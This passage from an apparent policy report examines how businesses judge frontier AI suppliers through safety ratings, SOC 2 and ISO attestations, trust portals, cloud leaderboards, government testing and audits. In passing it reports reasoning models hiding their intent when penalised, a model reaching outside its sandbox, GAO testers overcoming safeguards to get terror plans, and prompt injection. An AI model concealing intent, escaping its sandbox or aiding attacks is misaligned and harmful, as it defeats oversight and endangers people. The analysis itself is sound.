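Raters didn't design the grades for procurement, so they could fairly call most of these objections irrelevant. The Future of Life Institute says in the two-page summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies and help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty promises. The stated objective of SaferAI's ratings site, quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, is to improve risk management and make developers more accountable. The 2025 transparency index is addressed largely to policymakers and identifies where its researchers think stronger intervention is necessary.

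Stelling and colleagues say their assessment could inform buyers as well as regulators, investors and campaigners. They call these buyers "deployers", meaning companies that build frontier models into products. They suggest deployers could use the assessment to understand the operational or legal risks they might inherit from a developer, but they don't describe any deployer that has done so.

Other signs of interest from buyers are similarly indirect. eWeek presented the summer grades as a matter of vendor governance, and Nemko Digital advises companies to use the Foundation Model Transparency Index as a first filter. Both examples show that people who write for buyers consider the ratings relevant. A tender or purchasing policy that cited a grade would be much better evidence, because the organisation would have to apply it to real suppliers, though it might do so only by recording the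 grade on a form.

Press coverage is easier to demonstrate. The Future of Life Institute lists the New York Times, the Financial Times, Reuters and Nature among the outlets that covered its winter edition. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), published in Fortune, compared the results to a report card that companies wouldn't want to put on the fridge. The headline singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for some of the worst grades. Executives at Meta are likely to notice such a headline, even if its customers don't.

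Meta's later behaviour fits the idea that such pressure works. In the winter edition, the institute advised Meta to answer its survey. Meta did so for the next edition and moved up two places. Answering is itself an indicator, so Meta gained something by replying, whatever it said. Anthropic had promised in 2025 to publish its whistleblowing policy, and by the summer of 2026 both it and OpenAI had done so. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the winter edition, had already called the five survey replies the institute received "a win for transparency".

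But other causes could explain these changes, which all took fairly little effort. Reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership, which may have mattered more than a bad grade. xAI answered the winter survey but not the summer one. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. A company that kept such a pledge could lose its lead over competitors, while answering a survey takes a few days of staff time. Reputational pressure may be enough to get companies to answer surveys but not to keep these pledges.

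Staff and investors may also put pressure on developers. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. A researcher with several job offers might well compare developers' safety grades, and would have more reason than most customers to care about the existential safety domain.

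The ratings may have their largest effect through legislation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the summer results as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative in place. The institute's panel also concluded that safety could no longer depend on companies governing themselves. California can already fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the safety framework it published, but Stelling and colleagues found that the wording of many frameworks leaves developers so much discretion that outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had kept their commitments. Lawmakers could respond by requiring specific thresholds, which developers would have to meet whether or not any customer had asked.

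## Why buyers rely on security attestations and reputation

Few buyers seem to look up an AI developer's safety grade, but many ask every software supplier for its SOC 2 report before they sign. Clarence Chio, chief executive of Coverbase, wrote in Corporate Compliance Insights that procurement teams demand the report, sales teams race to get one, and once the supplier hands it over, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". AI developers sell to the same procurement teams and have obtained SOC 2 reports too.

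### How a SOC 2 report comes about

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that accountants write under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to the AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, the reports help customers assess the risks of outsourcing a service.

The supplier decides which products its report covers. Every report includes security, and the supplier's management chooses whether to add any of four other categories, according to the accountancy firm Baker Tilly: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Processing integrity means that a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. It seems the most relevant category to whether an AI product gets things right, but OpenAI's *Trust Portal* doesn't list it among those in the company's latest report.

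Management then describes the system in writing and asserts that its controls are suitable. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a rule that managers close a departing employee's accounts within a day. An independent accountant tests the controls and gives an opinion on them. In a Type II report, the accountant also describes the tests and their results.

A SOC 2 Type I report covers only the design of a company's controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether those controls worked over a period. Google Cloud's *SOC 2* page states that Google issues only Type II reports. The main ones come out every quarter, and each covers twelve months.

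Suppose the accountant checks 25 employee departures and finds one account that stayed open for a week. She lists this as an exception, along with her test, how often the problem occurred and the supplier's explanation. She can still give an unqualified opinion, meaning that the controls met the criteria overall. This is the most common outcome for reports with minor exceptions, according to *Common SOC 2 Audit Exceptions and How to Avoid Them*, a guide from the audit firm CertPro. A buyer who asks only whether the opinion was unqualified won't learn about the open account, which could matter a lot if the former employee had access to customers' data.

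A SOC 2 audit produces a report rather than a certificate, so a customer has to read the report to learn the details. arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page for software architects, dates the criteria to 2017 and the revised guidance to 2022, when few companies had bought an AI agent.

### What the two ISO standards certify

To get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an organisation must show an outside certification body that it has a working system for managing information security. It must identify its risks, choose controls, make people responsible for them and check the results. OpenAI's certificate covers its API (the interface through which other software uses its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's portal also offers a statement of applicability, the document in which an organisation lists the controls it applies and justifies leaving out others.

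ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to AI. It sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving a system for managing AI, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). When Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, issued by the certification body Schellman, it listed rigorous testing "to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements. But an auditor can confirm that a company tests its models without confirming that the models did well. A developer could find that a new model refuses too few malicious requests, record the result, decide that its other safeguards are sufficient and still keep its certificate.

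The certificate also relates only loosely to any particular model. Anthropic obtained it in January 2025, before it released any of the Claude models described in this report. Certification bodies normally check every year that the management system still works, but they don't certify each new release.

ISO/IEC 42001 also does little to help buyers choose among the largest suppliers. Google Cloud has been certified since December 2024 (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). Microsoft holds a certificate for Security Copilot and for the models it offers through Azure, including OpenAI's. OpenAI lists the standard among its own accreditations and applies it to its consumer and business products. A bank that required the certificate might exclude a small vendor, but it would still have to choose among these companies on other grounds.

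### What developers offer on their trust portals

Developers have web pages, usually called trust portals or trust centres, where customers can get attestations and other evidence for a security review. A security analyst may visit no other page of the developer's website, and so may miss system cards that aren't on the portal.

OpenAI invites customers to start their security review on its portal, where they can request its SOC 2 report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, and download its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. OpenAI also says there that it complies with a payment card standard for the parts of ChatGPT that support purchases. The portal's front page doesn't mention OpenAI's system cards or frontier safety policy, which it publishes elsewhere.

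The compliance notices include one item on AI safety, a research post about catching misbehaviour in reasoning models. OpenAI's researchers found that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and it made the model hide its intent. A bank about to give a coding agent access to its systems might find this more relevant than the notice about payment cards.

Anthropic publishes its security attestations separately from its safety documents. Its help article for business customers lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and a configuration for customers subject to American health privacy law, and directs readers to the Trust Portal for copies. The system cards, risk reports and safety policies are on the Transparency Hub, which Anthropic introduced as a resource for users, policymakers and stakeholders. The hub directs readers to the attestations,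 but an analyst who starts from the help article could finish her review without coming across a system card.

Google Cloud's page on SOC 2 directs customers to a tool for downloading audit reports. The page lists Gemini Code Assist, Google's coding assistant, among the services the reports cover, but doesn't mention Gemini's model cards. In a white paper on Gemini in Workspace, its office software, Google sets out four questions for buyers. The questions cover privacy, protection from malicious use, the customer's own rules on data, and compliance, but not how often Gemini makes mistakes.

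Microsoft does more to connect the documents. Its page about the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also describes its Transparency Notes, which explain what its AI products can and can't do. A customer who visits for the certificate will at least learn that the notes exist. The other developers could probably do the same by adding a link to their portals, but this would help only buyers who want to read further.

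### Six questions from a bank

Suppose a bank wants to buy a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists Codex as in scope for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701, so the bank's security staff can mark all three as covered. The table compares what they could expect to learn from a SOC 2 report, a detailed system card and a frontier safety policy.

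| The bank's question | SOC 2 report | System card | Frontier safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will our data leak? | Partly: whether the supplier's own safeguards work, such as limits on who can see customer data | Partly: how often attackers can hijack the model with hidden instructions | No: its security rules mainly protect the model's weights |
| Will the agent stay within its permissions? | No: covers the supplier's controls on access, not what the agent chooses to do | Partly: how often the model overstepped in the developer's tests | No: may have rules on misaligned models, but no results for a product |
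| How often is it wrong? | No | Partly: benchmark scores, but not for the bank's own code | No |
| Will the model change without notice? | Partly: whether the supplier follows its own procedure for approving changes | No: describes a model at release | No: covers when the developer must reassess risks, not when it must tell customers |
| Who is liable for damage? | No | No | No |
| Could it help build a weapon? | No | Yes: test results and the developer's judgment | Partly: the thresholds and the safeguards promised |

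To assess the risk of data leaks, the bank would need both the SOC 2 report and the system card. The report might show that only a few of the supplier's staff can see the bank's code. But a prompt injection hidden in open-source software could make the agent send the code elsewhere without any help from those staff, and only the system card would cover how well the model resists such attacks.

A security attestation can fail to show large differences in how one company's models handle permissions. In tests, Mythos 5 reached outside its sandbox far more often than Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic's SOC 2 report could have been equally clean for both, because it covers how the company protects information rather than how its models behave.

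The contract has to settle who is liable and how much notice the bank gets before the model changes, so the bank's lawyers can do more on these questions than anyone who reads the developer's documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and none of these headings suggests that it sets a notice period for customers.

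The bank gets its fullest answer on weapons, a question in which it has little stake of its own. Of the other five questions, the system card partly answers three, the SOC 2 report partly answers two, and the safety policy answers none. These ratings are rough, and a shorter system card would answer fewer questions, but the card is at least as informative about this purchase as the SOC 2 report. Buyers must therefore have other reasons for preferring attestations.

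### Why attestations win

An outside accountant signs a SOC 2 report, whereas developers write their own system cards. The cards often include results from outside testers, but the developer usually decides what goes in. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it reports findings by testers such as METR and Apollo "where possible and relevant". Although the supplier pays the accountant, a bank that distrusts a supplier's account of itself has good reason to prefer the accountant's report.

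SOC 2 reports also follow a standard format, so an analyst who has read one knows where to look in the next. A standard format can be useful even when no outside auditor has checked the answers. OpenAI, for example, has filed its answers to a standard security questionnaire in a public registry, though they are only a self-assessment (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu*, 2024). System cards have no common questionnaire.

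A manager can also treat an attestation as a pass or a fail. Google Cloud publishes a table of certifications for Gemini for Google Cloud under the heading "Compliant?". The table has 14 rows, including ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, and a manager can see in a few seconds that the answer in every row is "Yes". There is no agreed pass mark for the share of tests in which an agent leaves its sandbox, so a manager who reads that figure may be unable to judge it, like the city official who couldn't judge an R-squared value.

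Existing staff know how to handle attestations because they already collect them from payroll companies and email providers. Fewer organisations have people whose job is to review AI. Review boards were the least common method in Responsive's survey, even though all 350 respondents, according to EMARKETER, worked at organisations that issue at least ten tenders a year. Organisations that buy less often are probably even less likely to have one. Without a board, a new AI product may well go to the security team, which will ask for the documents it knows. Public officials interviewed by Kuehnert and colleagues similarly described relying on certificates.

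Frontier AI developers also rely on security attestations when they choose vendors. Anthropic requires vendors that store, process or host its data or infrastructure to have a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. There is little reason to expect a regional bank to use less conventional checks.

An attestation can also become a term of the contract. In a guide for financial institutions, Google Cloud commits to comply with seven standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, for as long as the contract lasts. If Google stopped complying with one of them, a bank could point to a specific broken commitment. A system card contains no comparable commitment, since it records how a model performed in tests at release.

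Attestations probably also appeal to buyers as a defence. If a supplier loses customers' data, the head of security can show the board and the regulator that she collected the usual report. They are unlikely to fault her for not reading the system card's chapter on prompt injection. But this defence may be weaker than she expects. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that when a certification is flawed, the companies that relied on it may bear the liability.

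These advantages are much clearer for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 than for ISO/IEC 42001. Suppliers widely advertise the AI standard, but it is harder to show that large buyers insist on it. In its announcement, Microsoft presents its certificate as a way to help customers with their own compliance, but doesn't cover what it asks of its suppliers. Anthropic's rule for vendors refers to recognised certifications in general. Google Cloud's commitment to financial institutions, which are among the most demanding buyers of software, lists seven standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. Some buyers may still require it, and a buyer with no AI specialists could find it attractive for the same reasons as a SOC 2 report.

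### Reputation as a shortcut

Relying on a supplier's reputation takes even less effort than collecting an attestation. Most evidence that business buyers do this comes from practitioners' remarks. In Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, lawyers who advise on vendor management write that procurement teams may put speed ahead of rigour, particularly when a vendor has a strong reputation or "must know what they are doing!" They don't estimate how often this happens.

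Developers encourage buyers to rely on reputation. On its trust portal, OpenAI displays the names of 11 customers, including Morgan Stanley, PwC and Moderna. A smaller bank might reasonably infer that Morgan Stanley, which can afford more specialists, has examined the product and found it acceptable. But the smaller bank doesn't know which product Morgan Stanley bought, what Morgan Stanley uses it for or which safeguards it added. Nor does the smaller bank know how many of the 11 customers did their own checks. If the first three examined the product carefully and the other eight relied on them, the list represents only three reviews.

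Reputation probably helps buyers rule out unknown suppliers more than it helps them choose among the leading ones. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all famous, so a buyer who wants a well-known supplier could choose any of them.

A developer's good reputation could also carry some information about safety, if it rests partly on press coverage of the developer's system cards. To find out how common this is, a researcher would have to ask buyers why they trust a developer. Many might mention only its size, or that their competitors use its products.

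### How attestations fail

A supplier's attestation may not cover the product a customer is buying. OpenAI lists eight enterprise products, and two of them, ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence (a platform for voice and chat agents), are in scope for only two of the three standards. Google also sets the scope service by service, which can confuse customers. In the forum thread *SOC compliance for Google Vertex AI Gemini API*, a customer who had read that Google's Vertex AI platform complied with SOC 2 couldn't tell whether this included the Gemini models offered through it.

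Evidence can lose detail as one supplier passes it to the next. Salesforce, which uses OpenAI's models in its own software, offers customers a summary of a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system. The *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* covers five days of testing at OpenAI in December 2023. It leaves out any vulnerabilities the testers found, and Salesforce refers readers to the SOC 2 report for an assessment of how the company fixes them. A customer can keep the summary on file but will learn little from it beyond the fact that a test took place.

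The audited period can also end some time before a customer signs. Google covers this gap with a bridge letter, in which management summarises any material changes since the last report. These letters are useful, but the customer still relies on the supplier's own word for the most recent months, which may matter most with AI products because they change quickly.

A more serious problem is that the audit itself may be poor. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a startup that sold software to automate audit preparation, of faking compliance for its customers (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The author alleged that the startup fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that the audit firms approved the reports without proper checks. The allegations cover both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001.

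Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. The business magazine Inc. reported that several customers, including the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced they were moving to rival platforms. Their departure shows they took the accusations seriously, or feared their own customers would, but it doesn't prove the accusations are true. Delve had looked like a safe choice by the usual signs, with backing from the well-known startup investor Y Combinator and $32 million raised at a $300 million valuation.

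The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has provided firmer evidence of a wider problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice-president, as saying that some firms rely too heavily on third-party platforms without applying the professional judgment the standards require. One danger is that a firm gives different clients identical reports, risk assessments and sample sizes. In May 2026 the AICPA advised peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see signs of trouble, they may now compare about five files from the same firm.

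The closer checks under the new guidance should catch some of the worst work, but slowly, because firms have a peer review only once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A firm reviewed in early 2026, just before the new guidance, might not face the closer checks until 2029. Until then, buyers would have to judge the quality of that firm's reports without them.

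Buyers could catch some failures by reading the report. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes a client whose software developer claimed to have a SOC 2 report. The client and the auditors read a few pages together and realised that the report contained no accountant's opinion. The developer had put it together on its own. Anyone who knew what a SOC 2 report should contain could have noticed the missing opinion, so the client had probably accepted the claim without reading the document closely.

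This is only one anecdote, from a firm that sells audits, but it fits the lawyers' complaint in *The Delve Scandal* that organisations collect these reports without interpreting them. If a company doesn't read even the reports it prefers, its failure to open a system card doesn't show that it is indifferent to AI safety.

The lawyers advise buyers to ask which systems the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. The bank could ask OpenAI all of these questions about Codex and get satisfactory answers, but someone would still have to test how the agent behaves once it has access to the bank's code.

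## Cloud platforms, government testers and auditors that assess models for buyers

A bank that can't judge how a coding agent behaves could rely on someone who can. Hardly anyone who buys a kettle reads its electrical test report, because shops generally don't stock kettles that fail. Similarly, a cloud platform could test AI models before offering them, a government could publish test results, and an auditor or insurer could check a developer's work. If any of them did this well, it would matter much less that few buyers open system cards.

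An intermediary needs three things to replace a buyer's own reading. It needs the skill to assess a model, which many procurement departments lack. It should face consequences when it is wrong, such as losing customers or paying a claim, because otherwise it has little reason to assess models carefully. It also needs the power to keep a bad model away from the buyer, or at least make it more expensive. Without that power, it can only give advice, which the buyer's staff still have to read.

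Large cloud platforms seem to meet all three conditions. They employ machine-learning specialists, they risk losing customers when a product causes damage, and they decide which models to offer. But they also earn money from the models they host, so excluding one costs them sales.

### Microsoft's safety leaderboards

In June 2025, Microsoft added safety to its existing rankings of AI models by quality, cost and speed on Azure AI Foundry (now Microsoft Foundry), where its cloud customers choose and run models. The catalogue had more than 1,900 models at the time. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, wanted customers to be able to "directly shop and understand" what the models can do, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*.

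The safety leaderboards draw on three public benchmarks, as Liu (2025) explained at the launch in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*. The table adds details from Microsoft's later guide to its methods.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Better result | Microsoft's content filters during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | How often a model complies with harmful requests, from copyright violations to chemical and biological weapons | Lower | Off |
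| ToxiGen | How well a model recognises hate speech about 13 minority groups | Higher | Off |
| WMDP | How much a model knows about sensitive topics in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security | Lower | On, but they don't target these topics |

The main safety ranking uses only HarmBench. Customers can also plot safety against quality on a chart, where the models nearest the top right do well on both. Liu suggests choosing either the safest model at a given level of quality or the best-performing model that meets a minimum level of safety.

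The quality score averages results on tests of reasoning, coding, science and general knowledge. One of these is a chemistry test, so a model that knows a lot of chemistry scores higher on quality and may look worse on the WMDP leaderboard. The two results are consistent, because the same knowledge can help a drug company or a poisoner. But a customer who doesn't know what the tests contain could easily misread the results.

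Microsoft's platform also uses an easier version of HarmBench than the original. The score is called an "attack success rate", but Microsoft sends the harmful requests directly, without attack strategies. The original version disguised them with 16 attack methods, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* entry. Microsoft's score therefore shows how often a model helps someone who simply asks, without the extra effort a determined attacker would make.

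The Stanford entry also marks HarmBench as saturated, which usually means that leading models do so well on a test that it barely separates them. If one model fails 4 of the benchmark's 400 items and another fails 8, the second has twice the attack success rate, at 2% against 1%, but a gap of four answers could easily be chance. Microsoft's Liu wrote that most such benchmarks are saturated or poorly matched to the risk they are meant to measure, and that no single one can cover all of model safety.

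The three benchmarks cover weapons and cyberattacks, but none measures prompt injection or whether an agent stays within its permissions, the two things a bank would care about most. A customer comparing models on Foundry may therefore see more about severe harm than about the risks to its own business.

The leaderboards were still in preview in April and May 2026, almost a year after launch. Microsoft advises customers not to rely on preview features for production work. Some models in the catalogue have no results, and Microsoft gives priority to models it sells directly.

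PYMNTS reported in 2025 that the leaderboard could influence which models customers buy, but neither the launch post nor the two guides give any figures on its use. Microsoft could probably see which customers sort by safety and which model they deploy afterwards. It could also hide the safety scores from a random half of new customers and compare the two groups' choices, which would directly test whether safety information changes decisions. Few other organisations could collect this evidence so easily.

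### The models Microsoft had not evaluated

Microsoft said in a Transparency Note current in April 2026 that it had used its own responsible AI standard to evaluate the models it sells directly, but not the other models in its catalogue, including Anthropic's.

The difference is mainly commercial. Microsoft hosts and bills for the models it sells directly, under its own terms and with service guarantees. These models have included ones from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek. A customer that accepted only models Microsoft had evaluated could therefore have chosen Grok or DeepSeek, whose developers both got an F from the Future of Life Institute that summer. It couldn't have chosen Claude, whose developer got the highest grade, because Microsoft hadn't assessed Claude. The arrangement may have changed since, because by the summer Microsoft was describing Claude deployments hosted on Azure.

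Microsoft also tells customers to run their own safety evaluations whichever model they choose, and it provides tools for this. In the version described in the Transparency Note, one AI model attacks the customer's application and a second labels the responses by severity. The tests cover prompt injection, which the leaderboards leave out, by hiding instructions in documents and emails, and they are run on the product the customer is building. A bank without its own specialists could learn more from an afternoon with these tools than from the leaderboard. It would still need someone to check the results, because Microsoft warns that the labels can be wrong and that the tools work best in English.

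Microsoft also describes how it protects customers from malicious models that could compromise their systems. This is a security check, so a model could pass it and still give a bank's customers bad mortgage advice.

### Grok 4's restricted preview

A platform can also hold a model back, as Microsoft did with xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. xAI introduced the model in early July, days after its Grok chatbot posted pro-Hitler messages on X. Tom Warren of The Verge reported in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* that the posts alarmed people at Microsoft, which was preparing to offer Grok 4 on Azure. Microsoft red-teamed the model throughout July, and one source called some of the early reports "very ugly". The company planned a private preview for a handful of Foundry customers instead of a launch for all of them.

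Microsoft had moved much faster earlier that year. Chief executive Satya Nadella had sped up the launch of DeepSeek's R1 and then pushed to have Grok 3 ready for a conference in May, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), a summary of The Verge's report.

After the private preview, Microsoft made Grok 4 available to all Foundry customers, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* confirmed. Microsoft said it had worked closely with xAI over the previous month on "responsible design" and had run a suite of safety tests on the model.

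In this case, an intermediary did what buyers could hardly have done themselves. xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, so careful customers had little to read. For a while, most Foundry customers couldn't deploy the model there, whether or not they had thought about its safety.

The case is weaker evidence that platforms exclude models because of test results. The account of the red-teaming comes from unnamed sources, and Grok was in the headlines at the time, so Microsoft had reason to be cautious even if the tests had gone well. Stronger evidence would be a platform excluding a model that had a good public reputation but poor private results. Customers also learned about the early results from a journalist, and the press accounts don't describe what the testers found, so a bank considering Grok 4 that autumn couldn't tell whether the problem was offensive language, help with weapons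 or something else.

### CAISI and federal buyers

The US government tests models through a small centre in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), major developers have voluntarily agreed to let it evaluate models before release, mainly for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

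On 18 March 2026, the centre also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared purchasing services for federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the centre will help GSA develop ways to test models on USAi, a platform for federal staff. GSA says agencies can use USAi to try out models "prior to making procurement decisions".

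Under the agreement, the centre gives GSA tools and advice on choosing benchmarks, interpreting the results and testing models on real federal work. According to GSA, the two bodies also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. This could help with the problem American city staff described, of not knowing whether a performance figure was good.

Neither announcement includes a commitment to publish scores for individual models. A private company could use the guidelines if they become public, but it would have to run the tests itself. The agreement covers performance, security and whether a tool works in an agency's daily routine, so an agency could follow it carefully and still learn little about risks from weapons or loss of control.

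### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), focuses more on frontier risks. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and it gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

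The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model meets the threshold, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can then choose together which partners get early access.

Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order doesn't mention customers choosing a supplier. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. The testers have the skill to assess models, but under this order they can't block one, and buyers can't read their results. The government can still act by other means, as it did the same month when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

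The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

The order could help some buyers even if they see no results. It tells agencies to make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, to get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. A community bank might get a patch for a flaw that an AI model found, and the patch would be more useful to the bank than the model's benchmark score.

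If the government published its list of covered models, some customers would probably treat a model's inclusion as a recommendation. The banks that tested Mythos Preview wanted it because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities, so a label that officials intend as a warning could help a developer sell to security teams.

### What government testers publish

CAISI used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, but by August 2026 Congress was asking why the reports had stopped. The renamed centre still had no permanent head in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story also reports, citing two unnamed former officials, that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in it fear the centre could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology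 industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through a partner. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it developed with the centre. Its 600 chemistry questions have both harmless and harmful applications. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half of the questions accurately, and the best answered roughly 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. A chemical company might find the accuracy figures useful, but few banks would.

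A month later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published the results of a test that developers hadn't known about. In the spring, its staff had tried to get Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to help plan a terrorist attack. They ran one scenario per model, two involving a bomb and two an attack on the electrical grid. All four models showed some resistance, but the testers overcame it and obtained a plan within 12 hours each time. Outside experts confirmed that the plans were viable.

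FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* explains that GAO removed the models' names from the results, so a buyer can't tell which model did what. Even with the names, differences between the models could reflect luck or the task, because each was tested only once and the tests used two different scenarios. The report is more useful as evidence that safeguards are weak at all four companies than as a basis for choosing between them.

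### Auditors and the White House accord

An outside auditor could examine a developer's safety work much as accountants examine its security controls. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a voluntary commitment to audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of controls and audits. The companies agree to monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. The accord also provides for outside audits and board oversight.

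Unlike a SOC 2 report, such an audit would deal directly with frontier safety. But one page leaves little room for a common standard like SOC 2's, or for rules on who can get a copy of the audit. Without agreed criteria, one auditor might count the documents a company has written while another tries to make its models misbehave, and both could report that the controls were adequate. ABC News reports that the administration also hasn't said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

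The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith, without verifiable evidence. A statement that an audit took place would still require a good deal of faith from a buyer, much more than a published report with the tests, the exceptions and the auditor's opinion.

State legislatures could make audits compulsory, but their usefulness to buyers would depend on who receives the report. If only a regulator sees it, customers benefit when the regulator acts on it, but they can't use it to compare suppliers. If the developer has to publish a summary, it would need to be specific to help buyers, because a bank would learn about as little from "no material failures" as from the FactSheet vendors' "high accuracy".

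As with SOC 2, the developer would normally choose and pay the auditor, and the allegations against Delve show how badly this could go. An auditor of frontier safety would at least have fewer potential clients, and a conspicuous mistake about one of six famous companies could ruin the auditor.

### What an insurer could do

An insurer has the most direct reason to assess a model correctly, because it loses money when its assessment is wrong. Suppose a company wants cover for damage caused by an AI agent. The insurer estimates a 2% chance per year of a $1 million loss with one model and a 1% chance with another. The expected annual losses are $20,000 and $10,000, so before costs and profit the first policy should cost $10,000 more. The company's finance director could act on that difference without reading about prompt injection, and the developer of the safer model would have a commercial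 advantage.

To price like this, an insurer would need to know how test results relate to losses. Car insurers learn this from millions of claims on car models that stay on the road for years. AI developers release new models so often that many customers would have moved to a model's successor before an insurer had enough claims to judge it. Until insurers have enough data, they might find it more practical to ask how the customer uses the agent. For instance, whether a person approves every payment may affect the expected loss more than which leading model the customer chose.

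The premium would also reflect only the losses the policy covers, which would normally exclude harm from a stranger's use of the same model. An insurer could therefore reward resistance to prompt injection while giving developers hardly any reason to spend more on biological safeguards. Liability insurance for the developers themselves might give them more reason to do so, if victims could sue them and the policy covered very large claims.

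### What a buyer will be able to read

The table shows what each kind of assessment offers a private company at the end of 2026.

| Assessment | Can the assessor keep a model from the buyer? | What the buyer can read | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's leaderboards | Yes, on its own platform | Scores for some models | Now, in preview as of spring 2026 |
| CAISSI's work with GSA | Not from private buyers | Guidelines and checklists, if the agencies publish them | No date in either announcement |
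| Classified cyber assessments | Not under the order | Nothing | No publication required |
| Scale's DualChem | No | Findings from tests of about 30 models | Since October 2026 |
| Audits under the accord | No | A report, if the company releases one | Up to each company |
| Insurance priced on model safety | Only by raising the price | A premium | When an insurer offers such a policy |

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects its report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. A report on AI in general is unlikely to help a bank choose between Codex and Claude. The bank would probably do better to give both agents the same limited access to a copy of its code and see what they do.

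## Whether buyers reward frontier safety work

A bank that gives two coding agents the same limited access to a copy of its code will probably buy the one that makes fewer mistakes and stays within its permissions. Anthropic's leaders have argued for years that choices like this reward developers for taking safety seriously. If they are right, governments have less need to force developers to do safety work, because customers will pay for it.

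### The claim in Anthropic's words

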